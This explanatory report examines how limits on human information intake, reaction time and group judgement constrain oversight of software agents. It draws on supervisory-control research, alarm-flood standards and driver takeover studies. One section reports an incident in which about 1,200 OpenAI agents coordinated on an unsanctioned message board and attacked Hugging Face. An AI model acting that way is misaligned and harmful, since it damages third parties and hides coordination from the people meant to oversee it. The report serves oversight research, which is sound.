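# Limits of human attention, response time and group judgement in controlling complex systems with software agents

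## The people, the agents and the system they control

A human-agent group is one or more people and one or more automated agents that jointly run a system. An agent here is software or a robot that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Such groups help run power grids, financial markets, warehouse robot fleets and online services. The people are usually responsible for what the group does, but the agents take most of the actions, and in a busy group they take far more than the people could check one by one. How much control the people have in practice depends on how much information they can take in, how fast they can respond, and how much their performance varies, both individually and in groups.

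Engineers use the term supervisory control, which is older than today's AI, for an arrangement in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while machines do the moment-to-moment work. For example, an airline pilot dials in an altitude and lets the autopilot hold it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop held for the US National Research Council, describes operators who set the starting conditions for a computer, watch it and adjust it now and then, while the computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. Workshop participants also concluded that people cannot drop out of such a system altogether, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring,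 diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

Agents built on large language models (programs trained on text that can also plan and operate other software) change the division of labour. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes such an agent as working in a loop. It plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. An autopilot holds the altitude that the pilot chose, but an agent told to keep a website fast may move traffic, restart servers or rewrite a configuration file even if nobody chose those steps. Part of the planning and diagnosing on Sheridan's list has moved to the machine, so supervisors now have to understand plans they did not make.

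Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, use "collaboration" only for partnerships in which people and AI systems influence each other towards a shared goal. They use "cooperation" for largely autonomous parties working in parallel. The term "human-agent group" covers both. The difference probably matters for workload, because a person can check on a parallel worker from time to time but has to keep up with a partner.

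### What control requires

To control a system, people must observe its state, decide what to do, act, and see the effect before the state changes too much for the next decision to make sense.

An operator can watch a display and still not know what state the system is in. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, divide what an operator knows into what the display shows at that moment and a mental model, the operator's stock of inferences about the system. Their example is a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell whether the brake system is intact or has a slow leak that has not yet lowered the fluid to the critical level. If the light itself may be faulty, the driver cannot even rule out that the level is already critical. Moses and Shamo require an operator's knowledge to be sound, meaning that what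 the operator takes to be true is true. It must also be adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is behaving badly, even without knowing in advance everything it might do. Their formal model applies this demanding standard to the easiest case, one person with one machine, and each further agent adds to the state that somebody has to know.

People need authority as well as information to decide and act. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agent activity visible enough that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. They say this requires the power to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to a tool, roll back staged actions, or force manual operation. Someone who can approve an action but has none of these powers has very little control once it has begun.

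Operators need to see the effect of a change in time, because a reasonable correction based on outdated information can cause a new fault. Suppose an operator restarts an overloaded server, not knowing that an agent has just moved the remaining traffic onto it. The restart would have been right for the state the operator saw, but it now interrupts that traffic.

### Time available and time required

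Nuclear safety analysts have worked out the vocabulary for this with some care. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a necessary action, and its method appears in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* of 2022. The method lays each action along a timeline. The system time window runs from the start of the event to the point at which the action no longer does any good. A delay passes before the system produces a cue and the operators acknowledge it. Then:

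- time available = system time window − delay
- time required = time to detect, understand and decide + time to carry out the action

The NRC counts the time a plant takes to respond after somebody opens a valve as part of the time required. If success means bringing a reactor below a certain temperature and pressure, the time required includes the hours of cooling, which can be much longer than the time it takes to start the cooling.

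The NRC starts counting time available once the operators have acknowledged the cue. When a few people watch many agents, a warning may sit on a screen for minutes before anyone sees it, and those minutes should count as part of the time people need to respond. This report therefore defines **time available** as the time from the first sign of a problem to the moment when intervention can no longer prevent the harm. **Time required** is the time people need to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work. If no sign appears until after the harm is done, the time available is zero.

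Both quantities vary from one occasion to the next, so the NRC asks for a probability:

P(too late) = P(time required > time available)

The NRC's method separately estimates the chance that people who have enough time still err in detecting, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating. A group can fail by responding too late or by making an error, and a design that reduces one risk may not reduce the other.

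### Three degrees of human involvement

People are most closely involved when they must approve each action before the agent takes it. Reid and colleagues note that developers can build such approval checkpoints into the software that turns a model's output into actions. A person decides on every action, but may not always examine it first. The whole group can go no faster than its reviewers, so even urgent work has to wait for them.

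A person can instead supervise the agents and interrupt them when necessary. The agents go ahead unless somebody stops them, so they don't have to wait for approval. Protection then depends entirely on the supervisor noticing a bad action and reversing it in the time available, which won't happen if the supervisor is looking elsewhere at the wrong moment.

The third possibility is to set rules in advance that limit what an agent may access or change, how much it may spend, and which commands it may never run. People decide on the rules before the shift, without a deadline, and software then applies them at machine speed. The weakness is that a rule covers only the cases its author imagined, and agents that devise their own plans will sometimes encounter others.

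Most working arrangements mix the three. Reid and colleagues describe sorting actions by risk, so that automated policy handles low-risk, reversible actions and people see those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain. A **referral** is an action or question that an agent sends to a person for a decision. Wu and Or criticise evaluation schemes that assign a system one permanent mode, because the balance between people and machines can shift as tasks, goals and expertise change. An assessor should therefore ask which degree of involvement applies to which actions, and what happens to that division when things go wrong.

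### What makes the system complex

"Complex" has many technical meanings, but the features that matter for human control are many interacting parts, faults that spread, and deadlines set by the process rather than the operator.

Agents interact whenever one can affect what another does or knows. Reid and colleagues include interaction through messages and through reading and writing shared files, which is currently more common. After consulting a selection of industry representatives, they report that, as of mid-2026, they had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions, though agents working for different people could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. These findings cover a selected group of firms at one point in time, but they are enough to show that agents can interfere with one another without a direct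 communication channel.

Faults spread along these links when one agent accepts another's mistaken output as valid and builds on it. An organisation may also run many copies of the same agent, in which case a flaw in the shared design is present in all of them. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can pass through such a system faster than a person can intervene. The people on shift may therefore face errors in bursts, when they have the least attention to spare.

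The physics of heat and water determines how long a reactor operator has to act, and the operator cannot extend that time. In one NRC analysis of manual actions at a two-loop pressurised water reactor, engineers used simulations to find the latest moment at which an operator could act and still satisfy the safety criteria. By contrast, a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent can usually leave it until the next morning, even if the contract is intricate, and most of the difficulties discussed here do not arise.

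### The three limits and how they compound

The first limit is how much information a person can read, hear, keep in mind and draw conclusions from at once. In Moses and Shamo's account of knowledge, an operator can make only a small number of inferences in a bounded time, and long chains of inference overwhelm people. A complete log therefore does not guarantee control. The operator may not reach the line that matters, or may read it without connecting it to another line written by a different agent.

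The second limit is response time. People need time to notice a sign, make sense of it, choose and act, and some of these steps are hard to speed up. Faster software does not shorten these steps, although better displays and practice can. Coordination also takes time, so the NRC adds it to the time required whenever an action involves more than one team.

The third limit is variation, which averages don't show. The NRC observes that most crews' completion times cluster around a middle value while a few crews take much longer, so an arrangement that suits the typical crew can fail with a slow one. The NRC also includes stress, fatigue, training and staffing in its estimates of error. Adding people helps less than one might hope, because two reviewers who rely on the same summary may both miss what it leaves out. These are **dependent errors**, which several people tend to make together because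 they share information, pressure or tools, and they make the second check less effective. The NRC says that no opportunities to correct an error are truly independent.

These limits make one another worse. Overloaded people respond more slowly, because each new problem waits behind the ones they are already handling. The delay leaves them less time, so they hurry and make more errors. The NRC lists time pressure among the factors that increase error. In a complex system, an uncaught error spreads and sets off new alarms, which add to the load. The NRC also notes that successive tasks can depend on each other, since a crew that is slow with the first has less time for the next. Anyone who tests one limit at a time, without straining the other two, will overestimate how much control the people have.

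### A running example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. Three people on shift supervise 50 software agents that maintain an online service. Real systems do similar work. Reid and colleagues mention Microsoft's Azure SRE agent, which works across an organisation's infrastructure, and a trial at the Australian telecoms company Telstra in which agents detect an outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware.

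| Quantity (invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| People on shift | 3 |
| Agents | 50 |
| Consequential actions per agent per hour | 20 |
| Log text per agent per hour | 2,000 words |
| Share of actions that agents refer to a person | 1 in 10 |
| Time for a careful review of one referral | 3 minutes |
| Time until a wrong action becomes irreversible | 10 minutes |

A consequential action is one that changes the service, such as restarting a server or altering a setting. Each hour, the agents together take 1,000 of these actions, write 100,000 words of logs, and refer 100 of the actions to the three people. The other 900 go ahead under rules set in advance, and the only way to catch a mistake among them is to notice it in the logs or in the behaviour of the service.

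A further assumption is that an agent does not wait for an answer after making a referral. Its action takes effect at once, and a reviewer who rejects it must have it reversed, so the people are supervising with the power to interrupt. Waiting for approval would prevent wrong referred actions from doing harm while they were in the queue, but it would also delay the benefits of right ones.

With these figures, people have 10 minutes to respond if the first sign appears the moment the agent acts, and less if it appears later. A careful review takes three minutes, so somebody must pick up the referral within seven minutes, or within five if the reversal takes two minutes to work. If the sign appears four minutes after the action, six minutes remain to pick up the referral, review it and reverse the action.

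To judge this group, or a real one, an assessor first compares the information it produces with what people can take in, then compares the time available with the time required, and works out how many agents one person can supervise. The assessor then corrects these results for the decline in attention during repeated checking, for stress, fatigue and individual differences, and for how much better the group decides than its members, if at all. Finally, the assessor chooses what to change, tests whether the people can intervene in time, and judges how well the evidence supports the whole procedure.

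## Comparing the information a system produces with what a person can take in

The 50 agents in the invented example write 100,000 words of log an hour, which is more than three people could read. It is harder for an assessor to work out how much of the log they would need to read. Psychologists have mostly studied how much information people can take in, and control engineers how much a controller needs, but both measure information in bits.

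### What a bit measures

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so a message that names the one faulty agent among 50 carries log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. When some messages are likelier than others, an expected message carries less information than a surprising one. The mathematician Claude Shannon called the average over all possible messages the entropy:

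H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each message. If an agent reports "normal" 99 times in 100 and "fault" once, each report carries about 0.08 bits on average, however long it is, so even a very long log can contain little information.

The formula does not account for importance. A fault on a test server and one in the payment system may carry the same number of bits, but someone still has to know which one matters.

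### Judgement, memory and reading

The psychologist George Miller reviewed two limits that people have often confused in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). One is a limit on judgement. Listeners heard one tone at a time and had to say which of a known set of pitches it was. They rarely made mistakes with a handful of pitches but made many more with larger sets, and they never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits per tone, equivalent to telling six pitches apart perfectly. For loudness, saltiness and the position of a pointer on a line, the limit ranged from roughly four to ten categories. People do better when things differ in several respects at once. A supervisor therefore cannot reliably identify each grade on a dashboard that shows the health of agents in 12 shades of red, but varying the marker's shape or position as well would help.

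The other limit is on immediate memory, which holds about seven unrelated digits, letters or words. A word carries far more bits than a digit, yet people can repeat almost as many words as digits. Miller concluded that memory span depends much more on the number of chunks, meaning units the person already knows, than on the number of bits. Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), argued that people reach seven partly by rehearsing silently and grouping items on the spot. When experimenters prevent both, adults usually keep three to five chunks. Supervisors have little chance to rehearse when new messages keep interrupting them, so Cowan's figure is probably safer for planning. Someone who has to connect a line in one agent's log with lines from four others is already holding five items, the top of Cowan's range.

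Reading speed gives the most direct comparison with a log. Marc Brysbaert, in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019), pooled 190 studies and arrived at an average of 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. That is 14,280 words an hour, so:

100,000 words ÷ 14,280 words per person ≈ 7 people

Those seven people would spend all their time reading, with none left to think about what they had read, check it against the service or answer a referral. Brysbaert estimates that most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the log would need six to ten readers. That range is for ordinary prose, and a log full of server names and error codes probably takes longer to read. The three people on shift would get through about 43% of the log at best.

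### The estimate of 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, looked for a figure that would hold beyond reading. They estimate that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second, and they introduce the calculation with a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

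The last factor is small because English is so predictable. Each character adds only about one bit on average, a figure Zheng and Meister take from Shannon's 1951 work, whereas each keystroke on a 32-key keyboard could deliver five bits if every key were equally likely. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister explained the same result another way. The typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

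Calculating a person's information rate requires deciding which differences in their behaviour count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome the person eliminates each second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the typist presses it or whether they blink between keystrokes does not.

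Slow hand movements don't seem to explain why people's information rates are so low. Zheng and Meister look at competitors who inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded, so perception can be timed separately from movement. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and the inspection in one record solve took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected rates for a dozen activities, some of which appear here.

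| Activity | Bits per second, from Zheng and Meister |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a signal in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the strategy game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

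The rates differ by a factor of ten, so the headline number is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Several of the rates come from record holders, and an ordinary supervisor in the seventh hour of a shift is unlikely to match them. The entry for reading also looks too high. At five characters a word and one bit a character, Brysbaert's 238 words a minute is only about 20 bits a second. The same conversion puts the agents' log at about 139 bits a second, which would take seven readers at 20 bits a second, as before, or 14 at 10 bits a second. The lower rate may be more accurate for people who have to respond correctly to each line, but nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

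Some readers of the estimate object that a single glance takes in far more than 10 bits, but Zheng and Meister regard the feeling of seeing everything at once as an illusion. They estimate that the light receptors in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, but that behaviour uses about one part in 100 million of what the senses gather. People lose most of their resolution for detail and colour a few degrees away from the centre of gaze, and they don't notice because they can always look directly at what they want to see. Similarly, extra screens give a supervisor more places to look but don't increase what he or she can take in at any moment.

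Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, and J. Andrew Pruszynski made a more serious objection in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025). According to the university's article *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the count could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. Standing upright or recovering from a stumble requires continuous corrections that a typing test would not measure.

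Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing, but they don't address Sauerbrei's concern, which was how much information passes through the body's reflexes from moment to moment. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a world in which every edge lay within about 20 degrees of the vertical. Learning that the range of possible angles had shrunk from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to log₂ (180/40), or about two bits. This suggests that the brain stores little of what it sees without attention.

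The estimate still holds for deliberate tasks, such as reading logs, judging proposals and choosing commands. Sauerbrei called the findings for deliberate tasks "airtight". Someone steering a robot arm by hand may use the faster processing that Sauerbrei had in mind, so an assessor should not apply the 10-bit figure to that part of the job.

### How much information control needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, asked how many different responses a controller must have. His answer, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is the law of requisite variety. If D different disturbances can strike a system and the controller has R different responses, the number of different outcomes O cannot fall below the first number divided by the second:

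O ≥ D / R, or in bits, log₂ O ≥ log₂ D − log₂ R

To hold a system to a single outcome, the people controlling it need at least as many responses as there are possible disturbances. Suppose that any one of 50 agents can develop any one of four faults, which makes 200 possible disturbances. If the people have only five commands, each of which goes to all the agents, at least 40 different outcomes remain possible, and most of them will not be the one they wanted. If they had a separate remedy for each fault on each agent, they could in principle deal with every case.

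In this form, the law applies when different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response. A stop button is an exception, because it switches the service off whatever the fault. This makes it useful when nobody knows what is wrong, but it also means that even a trivial fault stops the service.

Ashby also proved that the information a controller receives limits how well it can control a system. A supervisor who has a remedy for each of 200 faults but cannot tell the faults apart can only guess which remedy to use.

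Control engineers later worked out how fast the information has to arrive. Nair and Evans, in *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates*, and Tatikonda and Mitter, in *Control Under Communication Constraints*, both published in 2004, proved versions of what engineers call the data-rate theorem. It applies to unstable systems, in which a small deviation grows if nobody corrects it. Let λ₁ to λₙ be the growth rates per second of the parts of the deviation that grow on their own. To keep the deviation within bounds, the controller must receive information at a rate B, in bits per second, such that:

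B > (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / ln 2

A deviation that doubles every second has a growth rate of ln 2, so the controller needs more than one bit a second. Suppose the controller knows that the deviation lies somewhere in a range one unit wide. A second later the range has doubled to two units. With one bit, the controller can identify which half contains the deviation, which brings the range back to one unit. At exactly one bit a second the uncertainty never shrinks, and at any lower rate it grows without limit.

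By this measure, the example requires very little information even when many agents fail. If all 50 agents had separate faults, each doubling every minute, the requirement would be 50 bits a minute, or just over 0.8 bits a second. One person can take in more than that, but the people may lack the controls to pass it on. If they can only say yes or no to referrals, they send at most 100 bits into the system by answering all 100 in an hour, or about 1.7 bits a minute. In principle, that is enough to contain one fault that doubles every minute, but not two.

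The theorem rests on assumptions that flatter the controller:

- The system is linear, so that doubling a deviation doubles its effects, and the controller knows the growth rates in advance.
- The sensor measures the right quantity and sends it in an ideal code, which the controller can read without effort.
- The bits arrive without errors or unbounded delay.
- The controller calculates perfectly and can make a correction of any size.

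People supervising software meet none of these conditions fully. The theorem also gives only the minimum needed to keep deviations bounded, and a system running close to that minimum can still deviate widely before it recovers. An agent can also delete a database in a single step, which a growth rate does not describe. The theorem is still useful for ruling out arrangements, because better training will not be enough if a group falls short of the minimum even under ideal conditions.

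In practice, the harder problem is often finding the few bits that matter. If 10 of the 1,000 actions in an hour are wrong, identifying them takes about 80 bits, which a person could take in from a list in about eight seconds. The full log contains about 500,000 bits on the conversion Zheng and Meister use, roughly 6,000 times as many, and takes one person seven hours to read.

### Alarm floods

Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, and their engineers have agreed on some limits. The usual references are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, and ISA-18.2, an American standard with an international counterpart, IEC 62682. The fourth edition of the EEMUA guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) points out that IEC 62682 contains requirements, while EEMUA 191 has no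 mandatory ones, so nobody can claim to comply with the guide.

In this field, an alarm signals a problem that requires an operator to act. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the limits from the standards and the third edition of EEMUA 191.

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
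| Highest number in any ten minutes | up to 10 | up to 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | up to 2.5% | more than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is one alarm in ten minutes because the operator has to assess the situation, correct it and see the process start to recover before taking on the next alarm.

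These limits are less scientific than their precision suggests. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, they come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote the documents. The magazine also says that over short periods the acceptable rate depends more on what each alarm requires of the operator than on the number of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre says the benchmarks suit large plants with a central control room and that other industries should adjust them.

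With that caution, an assessor can still compare the invented group with these benchmarks. The group sends 100 referrals an hour to three people, or between five and six per person every ten minutes. That rate would count as poor in a refinery, even on a quiet day. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because looking at a referral takes less time than steering a distillation column back to normal, but the gap is wide enough that whoever designed the arrangement should explain it.

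The best-known alarm flood happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK Health and Safety Executive, traces it to an electrical storm that morning. Lightning started a fire, and operators shut down most of the units but tried to keep the catalytic cracker running. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was closed, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in, filled the vessel and escaped into the flare system, which could not handle liquid. About five hours after the disturbance began, a pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

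In its full 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in about the last 11 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate, two operators dividing the alarms equally would each have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the highest number in the target column. The comparison is retrospective, since EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 both appeared after the accident. Chemical Engineering reports that peaks of more than 250 alarms in ten minutes are common in poorly performing systems, and that operators are likely to miss important ones.

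The operators needed to see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, and fewer alarms alone would not have shown them this. HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. The valve indicator was also false, so even an operator who read it carefully would have formed a wrong belief. In Moses and Shamo's terms, the operators' knowledge was neither sound nor adequate.

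HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for operators to have enough time to carry out the defined response to an alarm before the plant's condition gets worse. An alarm without a defined response takes up the operator's attention and gives no guidance on what to do.

### A record too long to read

Alarm standards are written for plants whose engineers decided in advance which signals the plant would produce. Agents built on language models can send one another any number of messages, and the record can quickly become too long for people to read. This happened in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged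 more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July.

At 30 seconds an item, reading them takes:

70,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 583 hours

Reading the messages would have taken one person nearly 15 working weeks. To keep up as they arrived, about five people would have had to read round the clock for five days, with more needed at the peak on 11 July.

Someone reading the agents' messages from the start would have had more than two days to act before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents posted their first message on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, 12 days after the first message and a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

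The investigators could not read everything even afterwards. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in all. If all three had read for ten hours a day, they would have had 180 hours, less than a third of what the messages alone required. They also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They estimate that they spent about $400,000 in credits for AI models over the whole investigation.

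METR acknowledges that this affected its results. The software that sorted messages into categories was especially bad at telling two of the categories apart, so the investigators merged them. A small part of the relevant communication was missing from the data. The investigators also thought that a word used throughout the record referred to a phase of a large project, until they learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent. Reading faster would not have prevented this mistake, because they lacked the necessary background knowledge.

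### What expertise and summaries add, and what they can hide

Experts gain most from that kind of background. Miller describes how Sidney Smith, a psychologist, trained himself to recode each group of binary digits as a single familiar number. He learned to repeat about 40 binary digits after one hearing, far more than the usual span. He could still remember only a limited number of chunks, but each chunk represented several digits. An experienced operator may see a rise in error messages, a slow database and a full queue as one familiar event, where a newcomer sees three problems.

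The advantage depends on the material being familiar. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when typing random characters. Expert operators probably slow down similarly when agents fail in a new way or write to one another in a shorthand the operators have never learned. An assessor who measures how fast staff handle familiar faults will therefore overestimate how fast they handle unfamiliar ones.

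A good summary display groups some of the information for everyone as an expert would. At Milford Haven, a display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have let operators see at a glance what otherwise took a long inference. HSE's 1997 report recommended process overviews that include such balances where appropriate. For the invented service, an hourly summary of 2,000 words would be a fiftieth of the length of the log and would take one person about eight and a half minutes to read.

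But someone, or some piece of software, has to decide what goes into that fiftieth. An average can easily hide a fault. Suppose 50 agents each take 20 actions in an hour, and one gets 10 of them wrong while the others make no mistakes. The error rate across all 1,000 actions is 1%, which may look healthy on a chart even though one agent is wrong half the time. Showing the worst agent's error rate next to the average would expose the fault.

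Summaries written by a language model can fail less predictably. The model may leave out the one unusual line because it resembles nothing else in the log, or it may misread a name, as METR's investigators did, and then build a clear and plausible account on the misreading. Readers cannot tell from the summary which lines the model left out. A summary also repeats errors in its inputs, so if sensors wrongly report that a valve is open, the summary will too. When several people rely on the same summary, the errors it causes in their judgements are not independent.

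People can guard against some of this by reading a small random sample of the original record and comparing it with the summary. METR's investigators used random samples for some questions, and in one sample of 30 transcripts they found a particular pattern in nine. That is enough to show that the pattern was common, though its true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Sampling is of little use for finding rare events. If one transcript in 1,000 contains the decisive action, a random sample of 30 has about a 3% chance of including it.

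## Comparing the time available with the time people need

A supervisor who has found the decisive line in a log still has to understand it, decide what to do, and act early enough to prevent the harm. Psychologists have timed noticing and deciding to within a few milliseconds, mostly with volunteers who sat still and knew that a signal was coming. Understanding is much harder to time. It can take less than a second or most of an hour, and some of the best evidence comes from accident reports. Adding up laboratory figures therefore gives a total that is far too short for most supervisory work.

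### Noticing a signal and choosing a response

Simple reaction time is the delay between a signal and a response when there is only one possible signal and one possible response, and the person is waiting for the signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65. After subtracting equipment delays, they found a mean of 213 milliseconds, rising by about half a millisecond per year of age. A 60-year-old supervisor would be about 22 milliseconds slower than a 20-year-old, a difference that hardly matters when supervising software.

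People take longer when they have to choose. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick, in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), arranged ten lamps in a circle and gave his subject a Morse key for each finger. A lamp lit up every five seconds, and the subject pressed the matching key. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps:

T = b log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely signals and b is a constant fitted to the measurements. The added 1 allows for the subject's uncertainty about whether to respond at all. A year later the American psychologist Ray Hyman also varied how often each light came on. He found that what counts is the entropy H, the average information per signal, which gives the general form of what psychologists now call the Hick-Hyman law:

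T = a + bH

The constant a covers the parts of the response that don't depend on the choice.

Zheng and Meister's figure of about 5 bits a second for laboratory choices corresponds to a b of 0.2 seconds per bit. Hick's formula then gives 0.2 seconds for a single lamp, close to the simple reaction time that Woods and colleagues measured, and about 0.7 seconds for ten lamps. For 50 agents, each with its own button, it gives 1.1 seconds. Each doubling of the options adds about 0.2 seconds, so on this evidence choosing among known remedies would take almost none of the time before a ten-minute deadline.

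Hick's law assumes that people already know which response belongs to which signal. Someone looking for a command in a randomly ordered list has to read the entries one by one, so the search time grows in proportion to the list's length. A panel with each remedy beside its own warning light resembles Hick's apparatus, but in a folder of 200 unsorted procedures an average search would take about 100 seconds at one second a title. People also respond faster to likely signals than to rare ones. The faults of a reliable agent are rare, so its supervisors will probably respond more slowly than people in an experiment who see a fault every few seconds.

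### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have studied drivers more thoroughly than any other group of people who take over from automation. When a self-driving car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it signals the driver to take the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times across 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. One of the fastest groups had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it on average.

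The driver has to perceive the request, understand what is happening on the road, choose between braking and steering, move hands and feet back to the controls, and carry out the choice. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions tested in the same study to find out what lengthens or shortens this process.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time available | +1.35 s |
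| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual request alone | −1.41 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |

The results for closed eyes, sound and vibration, and anticipation are each based on five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, because it also appeared when Zhang and colleagues compared results across studies. Posture is part of the explanation. In one experiment they cite, moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the request. A software supervisor who must first find a laptop, log in and pass a security check faces a similar delay, probably of minutes.

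Drivers with more time available took longer to take over, checking their mirrors and adjusting their seats first, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. Some studies in the review found that drivers under pressure braked or steered quickly but hazardously. Response times measured under a generous deadline therefore don't show how fast people could be. Tightening the deadline gives faster times, but these don't show how well people would respond.

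People do better on a second attempt, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same participants went through several conditions, so many had practised before the later measurements. A supervisor facing a first real emergency won't have had a practice run that day. Only five of the studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. It gives a mean of 1.14 seconds for the manufacturers' cases, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues. The two sets differ in drivers and situations as well as equipment, so the gap doesn't show that simulators make everyone slower, but it does make it unwise to apply a number from one setting to another.

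Takeover time also leaves out the time the car needs to respond after the driver acts. Researchers commonly end the measurement when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 76 metres during a takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it then needs about another four seconds and 55 metres to stop.

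Liang and colleagues conclude from 100 articles that outcomes improve when drivers have more time than they need to take over, but get worse again when the warning comes far too early. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm, or become less alert. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, but say this approach needs further investigation.

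### Why slow responses matter more than the mean

Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of a collision depends on outliers rather than the mean. They also found that the mean takeover time and its standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable. Response times are skewed because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so unusually fast responses don't balance unusually slow ones.

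Drivers in no hurry show this pattern too. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured noncritical takeovers lasting from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a heavy tail of slow ones, and argued that researchers should publish the whole distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that some drivers never responded at all and were left out of the reported means.

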